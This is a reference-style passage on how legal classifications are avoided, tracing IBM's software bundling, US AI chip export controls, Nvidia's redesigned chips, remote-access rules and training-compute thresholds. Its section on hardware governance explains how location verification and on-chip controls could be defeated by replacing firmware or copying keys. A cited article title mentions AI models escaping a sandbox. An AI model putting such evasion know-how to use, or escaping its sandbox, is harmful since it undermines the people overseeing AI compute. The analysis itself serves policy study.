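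California tax law also distinguishes programs a computer needs to function from other software. Section 6010.9 of the state's Revenue and Taxation Code exempts programs written to a customer's order from sales tax, except for a "basic operational program". The state's property-tax law uses the same term for the control part of an operating system, which it describes as fundamental and necessary to the computer's functioning. County assessors generally value these programs along with the computer and leave other programs out. This test is close to IBM's "essential to run the hardware", but programs that met IBM's test were free under its pricing policy, whereas those that meet California's are taxable.

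A classification can therefore be right for one purpose and wrong for another. Calling microcode a program makes sense when the worry is that somebody will copy it. If the worry is that a manufacturer will withhold something the machine's owner needs, it makes more sense to treat microcode as part of the machine. An assessor taxing business equipment may care mostly about whether the program adds to its value. A legislator who borrows a definition of software from copyright law also borrows a judgment about copying, which may have nothing to do with the new law.

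### Relabelling, redesign and real change

If the class depends on the purpose of the law, so does whether somebody has avoided it. Avoidance here means getting outside a rule's definition while keeping whatever the rule was meant to deal with. It can be legal, and it doesn't require an intent to defeat the rule.

Suppose a court had ordered IBM in 1977 to sell its database software separately so that other companies could compete. IBM could have kept the same program in the same place and called it "file support". This would be relabelling, which changes a product's name, and so its legal class, without changing the product. IBM could also have rewritten the database as microcode and announced that the machine now managed records by itself. This would be redesign, which does change the product, but customers would still receive IBM's database with the computer and competitors would be no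 better off. Or IBM could have let customers buy the computer without the database at a lower price, and given competitors the information they needed to connect their own. That would be a real change, because it would remove the problem that led to the order.

Relabelling is usually the easiest to recognise, since anyone who can compare the thing before and after will find no difference. But a new name sometimes accompanies a real change. When IBM renamed its microcode "Licensed Internal Code", the new name came with a licence that limited what customers could do.

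A redesign that avoids a definition can be hard to tell from a real change, and an engineer's description may not be enough to distinguish them. IBM made disk functions faster on the System/32 by moving them into microcode, which was a real improvement for customers. If a rule had required IBM to price system software separately, the same move would also have taken those functions outside the rule. A regulator would have to ask whether the problem the rule addressed remained, and could answer without deciding why IBM had made the change.

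### Regulatory arbitrage, rules and standards

Lawyers have studied this behaviour mostly in finance and tax. *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010), by the tax scholar Victor Fleischer, describes regulatory arbitrage as exploiting a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its legal treatment. In many countries, for example, a company can deduct interest paid to lenders from its taxable profit, but not dividends paid to shareholders. It therefore has a reason to raise money through a contract that legally counts as a loan but exposes the investor to much the same risks as a share.

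Such gaps are hard to eliminate because a law has to sort transactions into a few classes, while lawyers can vary the terms of a contract almost without limit. Fleischer also stresses that arbitrage has drawbacks. The structure with the best legal treatment may be worse commercially, and a company that pushes too hard may damage its reputation or provoke a change in the law. Companies therefore leave many gaps unused. A company that redesigns a computer faces similar drawbacks, often greater than those of redrafting a contract.

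How easily people can exploit a gap also depends on the form of the law. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow, compares two forms. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, specifies what the law requires before people act. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves a judge to decide much of this afterwards.

Kaplow compares rules and standards mainly by cost. A rule costs more to write, because officials have to gather information and settle the details in advance. A standard costs more to use, because everyone who wants to obey it needs advice and every court has to decide again what it means. If writing the rule costs R more and each use saves s, the rule is cheaper overall after more than R/s uses. For example, a precise definition that costs an extra $1 million to write and saves $5,000 in legal work per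 case pays for itself after 200 cases. Standards are better suited to unusual situations that rarely recur.

Kaplow points out that legislators can write a detailed rule and that a judge can apply a standard crudely, contrary to what people often assume. The choice between a rule and a standard still matters for avoidance. Under a rule, people know exactly where the line is before they act, which helps both those who want to comply and those who want to stop just short of it. Under a standard, a judge can decide that a redesigned product raises the same problem as the old one, but honest companies are less sure where they stand.

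IBM's 1969 test looked like a standard, because deciding whether a program was "essential to run the hardware" required judgment. The task force's shortcut of asking which division had written the program was closer to a rule. But IBM both wrote and applied the tests, so no independent judge could check whether it was using them honestly. A standard protects against avoidance better than a rule only if someone other than the regulated party makes the final decision.

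### Five conditions

IBM's history and these arguments suggest a working test for how easily a company can avoid a definition. It is a rough guide for use in this reference, and neither Fleischer nor Kaplow proposes it in this form. A definition is easy to avoid if

1. duties, prices or other consequences depend on the class,
2. the company that the definition would bind controls the label or the design,
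3. something on the other side of the line can serve the same purpose,
4. crossing the line costs little, and
5. outsiders can't readily check what the company has done.

Avoiding the definition gains nothing unless the first condition is met. The second and third conditions make avoidance possible, and the fourth determines whether the gain is worth the effort. These conditions are mostly matters of degree, so a definition that meets all four weakly may be harder to avoid than one that meets three strongly.

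The fifth is the least certain. The export rule on encryption was easy to avoid, even though customs officers could tell a book from a disk at a glance, because the same code could travel in either form and the rule allowed the book. Checking does little good when the substitute is legal. Secrecy matters more when a company has only relabelled something, or when the definition depends on function or purpose, as IBM's test did.

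| Condition | IBM in 1969 | IBM in 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences depend on the class | yes, IBM's own prices | yes, whether customers needed a separate licence |
| The company controls label or design | yes, both | yes, both |
| Substitutes across the line | some, such as decimal arithmetic in circuits or in the operating system | yes, a database could sit above or below the Machine Interface |
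| Crossing is cheap | relabelling was, redesign often was not | relabelling was, redesign took years and cost speed |
| Outsiders can't readily check | partly, because prices were public but "essential" was vague | partly, because IBM published what the code did but outsiders could hardly judge where it had to be |

In 1969 IBM met the second condition more completely than almost any regulated company could, because it could change the test at will. But there was no outside duty for it to avoid. A new label would also have done little to protect it from the antitrust judgment it feared, because a judge would have asked how the bundle affected competition.

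By 1978 IBM was technically much better able to move a function across the line between software and hardware, and the database was a function other companies wanted to sell. But moving it was expensive, and if IBM had only wanted to keep a program off its price list, it could have changed the list.

The result would have been different if an unbundling order had been in force. IBM was going to build the high-level interface anyway, so putting a database underneath it would have added relatively little cost. An order that applied to "software" would then have met all five conditions to some degree, and IBM could have defended the design with sincere technical papers.

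## Which chips and computing clusters AI rules cover

Unlike IBM, makers of AI chips have to obey an outside rule that depends on how their products are classified. Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and it identifies those chips by measures of performance. Nvidia, the largest maker, has several times modified a chip to fall just under the limits, and officials have repeatedly revised what they measure. Similar difficulties arise when a company links thousands of chips into a cluster, or rents them out over the internet without shipping anything.

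### How the rule measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, keeps the list of goods that need an export licence. It was using performance formulas long before anyone made AI chips. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), for example, replaced a count of theoretical operations per second with a weighted count of floating-point operations. AI chips now have their own entry on the list, numbered 3A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

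total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Many chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length cancels the difference. A speed of 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and one of 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

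The other measure is performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) in square millimetres. Only dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in newer manufacturing processes, count towards the area.

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
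| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Nvidia's A100, the chip in the earlier example of training compute, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 312 × 16, or 4,992. Its die measures 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 6.0. Either figure puts it in 3A090.a.

The entry has a large exception for chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres. It doesn't cover such a chip if its TPP is under 4,800, whatever its density. If the TPP is 4,800 or more, the chip is covered, but an exporter may be able to use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. Data-centre chips in 3A090.b can also qualify. According to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) on the chip rules, for exports to China the exporter sends BIS a notice with a data sheet showing how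 the maker designs and markets the chip. BIS then has 25 days to demand a full licence application, which it can do because of the chip, the buyer or the quantity.

BIS has changed where exporters need a licence more often than it has changed the formula. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November 2026, rescinded a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that BIS had never enforced. Exporters still need a licence for China, for other countries under a US arms embargo and for many more that BIS treats as security risks. The rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be passed on, but it exempts companies with US headquarters if the exporter reports the sales. Following an executive order, the rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", but this doesn't change which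 chips are covered, because entry 3A090 uses numerical criteria.

### A gaming card in two versions

The Nvidia RTX 4090 is a graphics card for video games, but its chip does the same kind of arithmetic as an AI chip. When BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, the card exceeded the limit. About two months later, Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for China, which used the same die with fewer processing cores enabled. The table gives the results from Nvidia's published specifications.

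| | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090 D |
|---|---|---|
| Working cores | 16,384 | 14,592 |
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 661 | 588 |
| TPP | about 5,290 | about 4,710 |
| Die area (square millimetres) | 609 | 609 |
| Performance density | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| Covered by 3A090 | yes | no |

The 4090 D has 11% less processing performance than the 4090, which puts it 2% below the threshold in 3A090.a. Its performance density is still well above 5.92, so the entry would cover a data-centre chip with the same figures. The 4090 D is exempt only because Nvidia designs and markets it for gamers.

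Nvidia also sold the L40S, a data-centre product built around the same type of die as the 4090. The classification therefore depends partly on what a seller says about its product, as it did when IBM decided which programs were part of a machine. It also reflects a difference in hardware. The 4090 lacks the fast connections of Nvidia's leading data-centre chips, which makes it a poor choice for a large training cluster. But a buyer can still put it in a server, and the missing connections hardly matter for work that one card can handle alone.

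### From the A100 to the H200

In August 2022 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and its successor, the H100, to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement would also apply to any future chip that matched the A100 in both calculating speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Link speed matters because the chips in a cluster have to exchange results constantly.

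BIS put both measures into the first version of 3A090, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). According to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*, the thresholds were 600 gigabytes per second for the links and 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, equivalent to a TPP of 4,800. The rule covered only chips that reached both. Nvidia made the A800, which was compatible with the A100 but had its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It also slowed the H100's links to make the H800, and left the calculating speed of both chips unchanged.

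Nvidia started making the A800 in the third quarter of 2022 (Euronews, 2022), before BIS published its rule on 7 October. The company would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department. It probably didn't need to consult them, since it already knew from the August letter which two measures mattered.

BIS rewrote the entry a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new version dropped the link-speed criterion, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own, and the A800 and H800 were covered. Fortune (2023) reported that the government applied the change to Nvidia immediately rather than on the official date in November, and that the company's shares fell after a report that it might have to cancel $5 billion of Chinese orders.

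BIS also added a performance density test. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said this was meant to prevent "chiplet workarounds", in which a company strings together small chips that are each below the limit. Otherwise, a maker could divide one powerful chip into four parts with a TPP of 1,700 each. Under the density test, a part with that TPP escapes the controls only if it is physically large. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,000 needs a density below 1.6 to escape them, which means more than 2,500 square millimetres of silicon, about three times the largest die that manufacturers can normally make.

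A maker could also lower the density by adding silicon that does nothing. BIS made this expensive by leaving dies with older, planar transistors out of the area count. Its answers to exporters' questions closed other gaps by specifying that memory on the logic die counts towards the area, separate stacks of memory do not, and every level of stacked logic counts.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9, just low enough to fall outside both tests in 3A090.b. It had only 15% of the H100's TPP, a much deeper cut than before. But BIS no longer measured link speed, so Nvidia could restore the full 900 gigabytes per second. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 had at launch, 4.0 terabytes per second compared with 3.35.

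Memory speed matters most when a chip runs a trained model. To produce each token for a single user, the chip has to read nearly all the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them at most 57 times per second and the H100 about 48 times. The H20 could therefore be slightly faster than the H100 on that task, even though the H100 has more than six times its TPP. For training, or for serving many users at once, the H100 was still much faster.

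In April 2025, without changing the formula, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for the H20 and for other chips with comparable memory or link speeds. In August it agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into the regulations in January. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. It now considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. The TPP limit looks fitted to AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names and which has a TPP of about 20,900. The rule changed how BIS reviews licence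 applications for the H200, which is still a covered chip.

| Date | What the government measured | What Nvidia sold to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | calculating speed and link speed together | A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | TPP, alone or with performance density | H20, with a much lower TPP and faster memory |
| April 2025 | memory and link speed, by letter | nothing comparable until the government agreed to license the H20 |
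| January 2026 | TPP and memory bandwidth, to decide how to treat applications | H200, unchanged, if BIS grants a licence |

Nvidia's responses were all redesigns in the sense of the previous section, but they gave up very different amounts of performance. The A800 kept all of the A100's calculating speed, so it hardly reduced the capability that worried the government. The H20 did reduce that capability for training, but Nvidia recovered some of the lost performance through a property that the 2023 formula didn't measure.

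The 2026 rule guards against moving capability from one measure to another. Exporters can count memory bandwidth as a link to other chips, but any they don't count that way must count as memory bandwidth, regardless of where the memory is or how the chip reaches it. Exporters must also explain any change in a chip model's specifications since its launch, which makes it harder to sell a different chip under a familiar name.

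### Fuses, firmware and theoretical maximums

A designer can limit a chip by leaving circuits out of the silicon. Another way is to build the full chip and have the factory blow fuses, tiny links that are hard to restore once destroyed. A third is to leave the chip intact and use firmware to keep some circuits switched off or running slowly. These methods range from fixed to changeable, much as hardwired control, microcode in ROM and loadable microcode did. Chips limited in different ways can have the same measured speed.

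The 2022 entry covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second, according to ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). If a customer could have restored the A800's links to that speed by loading new firmware, the chip would have been covered from the start. Nvidia evidently had this wording in mind when it said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. A spokesperson attributed this to the hardware in AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*.

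Outsiders could not easily check the claim. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* guessed that Nvidia had used a lock like the one it put on some gaming cards in 2021 to make them less useful for mining cryptocurrency. If so, the A800's limit might also have been removable. Nvidia accidentally lifted the mining limit on one card with a test driver, and by 2022 mining programs could bypass it on others. No similar unlocking of the A800 became known, which is some evidence that its limit was harder to bypass.

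BIS removed the word "programmable" when it dropped link speed in 2023. The current entry requires exporters to calculate MacTOPS at the "maximum value theoretically possible", which is assumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. It doesn't mention fuses or firmware. For most chips the two values are the same, but they could conflict if a maker used firmware to switch off half of a chip's cores and advertised only the reduced speed. The theoretical maximum would then arguably be higher than the advertised value, because it would include the idle cores.

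The rule's purpose is best served by counting active circuits and any disabled ones that a buyer could realistically turn back on. That would include cores behind a weak firmware lock but exclude the cores that Nvidia permanently disabled in the 4090 D. BIS could make the entry clearer by stating this. It can't simply count every circuit on the die, because that would raise the TPP of many ordinary products for capacity that nobody can use. Even the H100 uses only 132 of its 144 processing blocks, because Nvidia switches some off so it can sell dies with small defects.

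Reprogrammable chips, which were hard to classify as hardware or software, are easier to deal with here. Entry 3A090 lists them by name among the chips it can cover. Their speed depends on the file the buyer loads, but the exporter has to use the theoretical maximum, so it doesn't matter whether the chip is blank when exported.

BIS has also reduced its reliance on what designers claim. Under rules from January 2025, a factory that makes an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a. An approved designer can overcome the presumption by attesting to the chip's TPP and performance density. Otherwise, the factory or an approved packaging company can show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Either may estimate the number by multiplying the die area by the transistor density of the manufacturing process. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre,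 a die of 250 square millimetres passes because it has at most 25 billion transistors, while a die of 400 square millimetres fails because it could have 40 billion. The estimate does not depend on the designer's marketing material or on the firmware the chip will run. The November 2026 rule left designers in some countries with fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

For H200 exports to China, an independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves. This is a much better check than a data sheet, but a speed test measures the chip as delivered and can't show how it would perform with different firmware. The rule requires the laboratory to confirm the chip's "technical capabilities and functions", which is broad enough to include looking for ways to unlock it, though whether laboratories actually look will matter more than the wording.

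Software can also raise a chip's useful performance without unlocking anything, and the rules don't count this gain because TPP measures only the theoretical peak. A developer whose improved programs bring its chips from 30% to 45% of their peak gets 50% more work from the same hardware. TPP also excludes the extra speed some chips gain by skipping multiplications by zero. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, whose links Nvidia had slowed to satisfy the 2022 rule. DeepSeek wrote its own communication software to make better use of those links, which recovered part of the lost performance.

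A rule that counted such software improvements would be hard to write. They belong to the user and come after the sale, so a chip could come under the rule years after its export because somebody wrote a better program. The chip's theoretical peak performance at least stays the same throughout its life.

### When many chips count as one

Most customers buy servers or whole racks of equipment, not loose chips. Before 2023, it could be unclear which part of the export list applied to, for example, a server that was also classed as encryption equipment. BIS then added a paragraph ending in ".z" to nine other entries, so that items in those entries are subject to the chip's licence requirement if they contain a covered chip. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that the agency's May 2026 guidance on companies with Chinese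 headquarters applies to these products as well as to the chips.

Counting a cluster is harder, because it has no natural edge. US rules have tried at least four ways of deciding what belongs together.

The 2022 export rules restricted items for use in Chinese "supercomputers", defined as systems with a total speed of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second. In 2023 a commenter asked what made the machines a single system. BIS replied that supercomputers typically had thousands of cores in one location with a high-speed connection, and that computers linked over long distances by the internet did not qualify. Another commenter warned that an operator could start below the threshold and quietly add equipment from other suppliers later. BIS answered that exporters were responsible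 for what they knew or should have looked into, but did not have to question every computer user in China.

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 used a different test for reporting. Companies had to tell the government about any cluster that

- had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI,
- stood in a single data centre, and
- had networking of more than 100 gigabits per second between its machines.

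An operator could have avoided the test by dividing the cluster between two buildings, but not by leaving out a few direct cables, because the connection could run through other machines. The order also didn't specify a bit length. An H100 performs almost 2,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and half that at 16, so the threshold was about 50,000 or 100,000 H100s, depending on which figure a company used. The TPP formula avoids this ambiguity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had settled such details.

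The licensing scheme that BIS published the same month counted chips by customer and year. *New BIS License Type C75*, a notice to exporters, describes an exception for small buyers that allowed each end user up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. The exception excluded sales through distributors, presumably because one customer's purchases from several sellers would have been hard to add up. BIS rescinded the scheme in November 2026.

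The rule that replaced it uses a threshold of 12 million TPP for computing power a data centre provides to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. That equals about 760 H100s, or 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second at 8 bits, which is less than a sixtieth of the 2023 reporting threshold. A cluster of this size, running at full speed at 16 bits, could train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in about 97 days.

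Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that "linked data centers" count together. These are sites that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a unified whole, including over digital links. Dividing a cluster between two buildings is therefore no longer enough to have the parts counted separately. But the firm also advises operators to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest, so deciding a network's boundaries now calls for legal advice.

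The definition still has an apparent gap because it is based on what a data centre provides, alone or with linked sites, rather than the total a customer rents. A customer might rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected companies and have 3,500 chips, with each company below the threshold. Splitting the chips this way would hamper work that needs constant communication between all of them, but would have much less effect on running finished models or training several smaller ones.

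### Whether renting is an export

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could legally rent one in another country. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this was legal because BIS had advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules. Exporting meant sending hardware, or sending software or letting somebody download it, so letting a customer send data to a machine abroad and receive the results did not count as exporting the machine.

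This was a reasonable reading of "export" when the concern was that a foreign government might take a computer apart or use it for hidden purposes. It fitted badly with a rule meant to keep computing power from Chinese AI developers, since a rented chip calculates as fast as one the customer owns. A commenter pointed out the problem after the 2022 rule, and BIS said in 2023 that it was also concerned, but it took three more years to act.

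The 2026 rule regulates the chips rather than declaring that renting is an export. A seller needs a licence to supply covered chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. If a data centre begins such a service later, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original sale. Centres that already provided this service have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". In its press release (2026), BIS said the rule would bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipment.

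Tying the duty to chips lets BIS act under its existing powers. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about past rentals contestable. The approach also requires BIS to make some awkward distinctions. For example, the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or posts for users of online shops and social media. Recommenders run on the same chips as chatbots, so the data centre has to know what its customer is using the chips for, and the customer has a reason to describe its work as exempt. A company may also be headquartered somewhere only on paper, although BIS checks its ultimate parent company too.

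A more direct solution would be the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. It would give BIS explicit power to control remote access, defined broadly as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from somewhere other than where the item is. That would end the argument over the word "export", but BIS would still have to decide by regulation how much access is too much. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't enact it before its term ends in early January 2027.

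### Hardware controls that run as firmware

All these rules depend on knowing where chips are and who uses them. Some proposals would use the chips themselves to provide this information. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025 and subject to the same January deadline, would require covered chips to be equipped before export with a way to verify their location. That mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical security. The bill uses 3A090 and related entries to define covered chips, so any weakness in those definitions would affect it too.

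One method of verifying location works like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and measures the time that the exchange took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal had to go there and back. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without obtaining the key.

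Firmware would normally receive the number, use the key and send the answer, although people call this a hardware mechanism and the key may be in the silicon. If an owner can replace that firmware, or copy the key to a device elsewhere, the measurement proves nothing about the chip. The governor on IBM's AS/400 had a similar weakness.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and rated how close each was to working. The ones that already work are mostly outside the chip. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, and power meters can roughly indicate how much computing a site does. Programs that classify work from signals such as power and network use have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their training.

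Counting operations on the chip is further away. The cheapest approach would use counters that the H100 already has. Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined owner, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia built them to find faults, not to enforce rules. A more secure design would put thousands of small circuits on the chip, each disabling part of it when a licence ran out. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Another design would place a separate processor inside a tamper-proof case, where it could monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This design would be easier to protect, but the whole system would depend on one part, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

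Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and four more years before enough chips had them. The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most are the least developed. He therefore argues that inspectors should be able to detect tampering, as they can with the seals on nuclear material, which is a more modest standard than making chips tamper-proof. This seems sensible for firmware in particular, because a manufacturer can more easily make changes detectable than prevent them.

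### How easily companies can avoid these definitions

The 2022 chip definition met all five conditions for easy avoidance. Billions of dollars in sales depended on whether a chip met the definition, and Nvidia controlled the design. Its A800 fell outside the definition but gave Chinese customers the same calculating speed as the covered chip, with only a third less link speed. Outsiders had to trust Nvidia's word that nobody could undo the change.

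The 2023 definition mainly affected the fourth condition, how much performance a chipmaker must remove to get a chip outside the definition. Nvidia had to remove 85% of the H100's TPP to make the H20, which no serious developer of large models would have chosen over an H100. That is a real achievement for the definition, although the H20 was still very good at running finished models. The gaming exception is weaker, since Nvidia had to remove only 11% to make the 4090 D. Factory estimates and laboratory tests have also improved checking, but only for some chips and some routes.

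Before November 2026, renting computing power was easier than redesigning a chip, because a data centre in Malaysia could provide the same power under a service contract. The new rule makes this harder above 12 million TPP, but data-centre operators and their customers, rather than Nvidia's designers, can now find ways around it by dividing contracts, separating networks and choosing how to describe workloads. These methods are often much less expensive than designing a chip, and BIS will find the contracts much harder to inspect than a chip.

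## Which models a training-compute threshold covers

Rules for AI models usually count the total number of operations the developer used to train the model, which, unlike the speed of a chip, nobody can measure in the finished product. The European Union, California and New York have all written thresholds of this kind into law. In December 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, fell below the threshold in the American laws. Critics had predicted since at least 2024 that better training methods would leave powerful models outside the rules, and the disclosure is the best evidence so far on whether they were right.

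### The legal texts

The EU has the lowest of these thresholds. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task, poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can try to show that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, note that the Commission can also amend the threshold to keep up with better algorithms or hardware.

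California's threshold is ten times as high. *California SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training used "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law's main duty, to publish a safety framework, applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a less stringent transparency report for the others. Only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure, although the Department of Technology recommends updates every year, according to the Governor of California (2025).

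New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's definition closely. Developers' duties under the act begin on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law on frontier models.

No federal statute sets a training-compute threshold. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California, calls for stronger state rules and contrasts them with the voluntary approach that has predominated in Washington. A draft federal bill written by Anthropic, which leaked in October 2026, set the threshold at 10^25. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices that wanted to see its policy ideas in the form of a bill (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was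 Unacceptable and Troubling*).

| Instrument | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 | What the text counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | in force | all work meant to enhance the model before deployment |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | in force | original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | duties begin January 2027 | much as in California |
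| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | revoked January 2025 | unclear for fine-tuning |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, and a cost above $100 million | vetoed September 2024 | fine-tuning under a separate test |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the American threshold. It required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that was to apply until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, no known model had exceeded that threshold by the end of 2024, while about 20 had exceeded the EU's.

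SB 1047 would have used the same figure along with a cost test. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his objection that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. His objection applied to that law too, but setting the threshold too high or too low has milder effects there because SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

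### What counts as training

All these texts compare a model's total training compute with a threshold, so what counts toward the total matters. Recital 111, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, counts work "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage, in which the model learns from a huge collection of text. Synthetic data is training material that another model has written. After pre-training, developers normally add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely.

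Suppose that a model with 400 billion parameters wrote 2 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. Suppose also that the smaller model later generated 6 trillion tokens of practice attempts during reinforcement learning and learned from all of them, and that its developer had abandoned an earlier attempt at pre-training halfway through. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes about 6, so reinforcement learning takes about 8 operations per parameter for each token.

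| Work | Calculation | Operations (× 10^24) | Running total (× 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 × 70 billion × 6 trillion | 3.4 | 9.7 |
| Writing the synthetic data | 2 × 400 billion × 2 trillion | 1.6 | 11.3 |
| Abandoned run | 6 × 70 billion × 7.5 trillion | 3.2 | 14.4 |

The EU's threshold is 10 on this scale. The model is below it if only pre-training and reinforcement learning count, and above it if the compute for synthetic data counts too. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count the compute used for synthetic data unless the data is publicly accessible. If the developer had instead downloaded 2 trillion tokens that somebody else had published, its total would have been 9.7 and the presumption would not have applied, even if the finished model had been the same.

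The guidelines also accept an estimate accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly estimated this model's total at 9 × 10^24 would be within the margin, since 30% more than that is 11.7 × 10^24. For a model this close to the threshold, the choice of estimating method could therefore determine whether its provider has to notify the Commission.

The abandoned run probably doesn't count. Article 51 refers to the computation used to train the model itself, and a run whose weights the developer threw away contributed nothing to that model. The answer would be different if the developer had restarted from a copy saved before the run went wrong, because the finished model would then contain the results of training up to that point.

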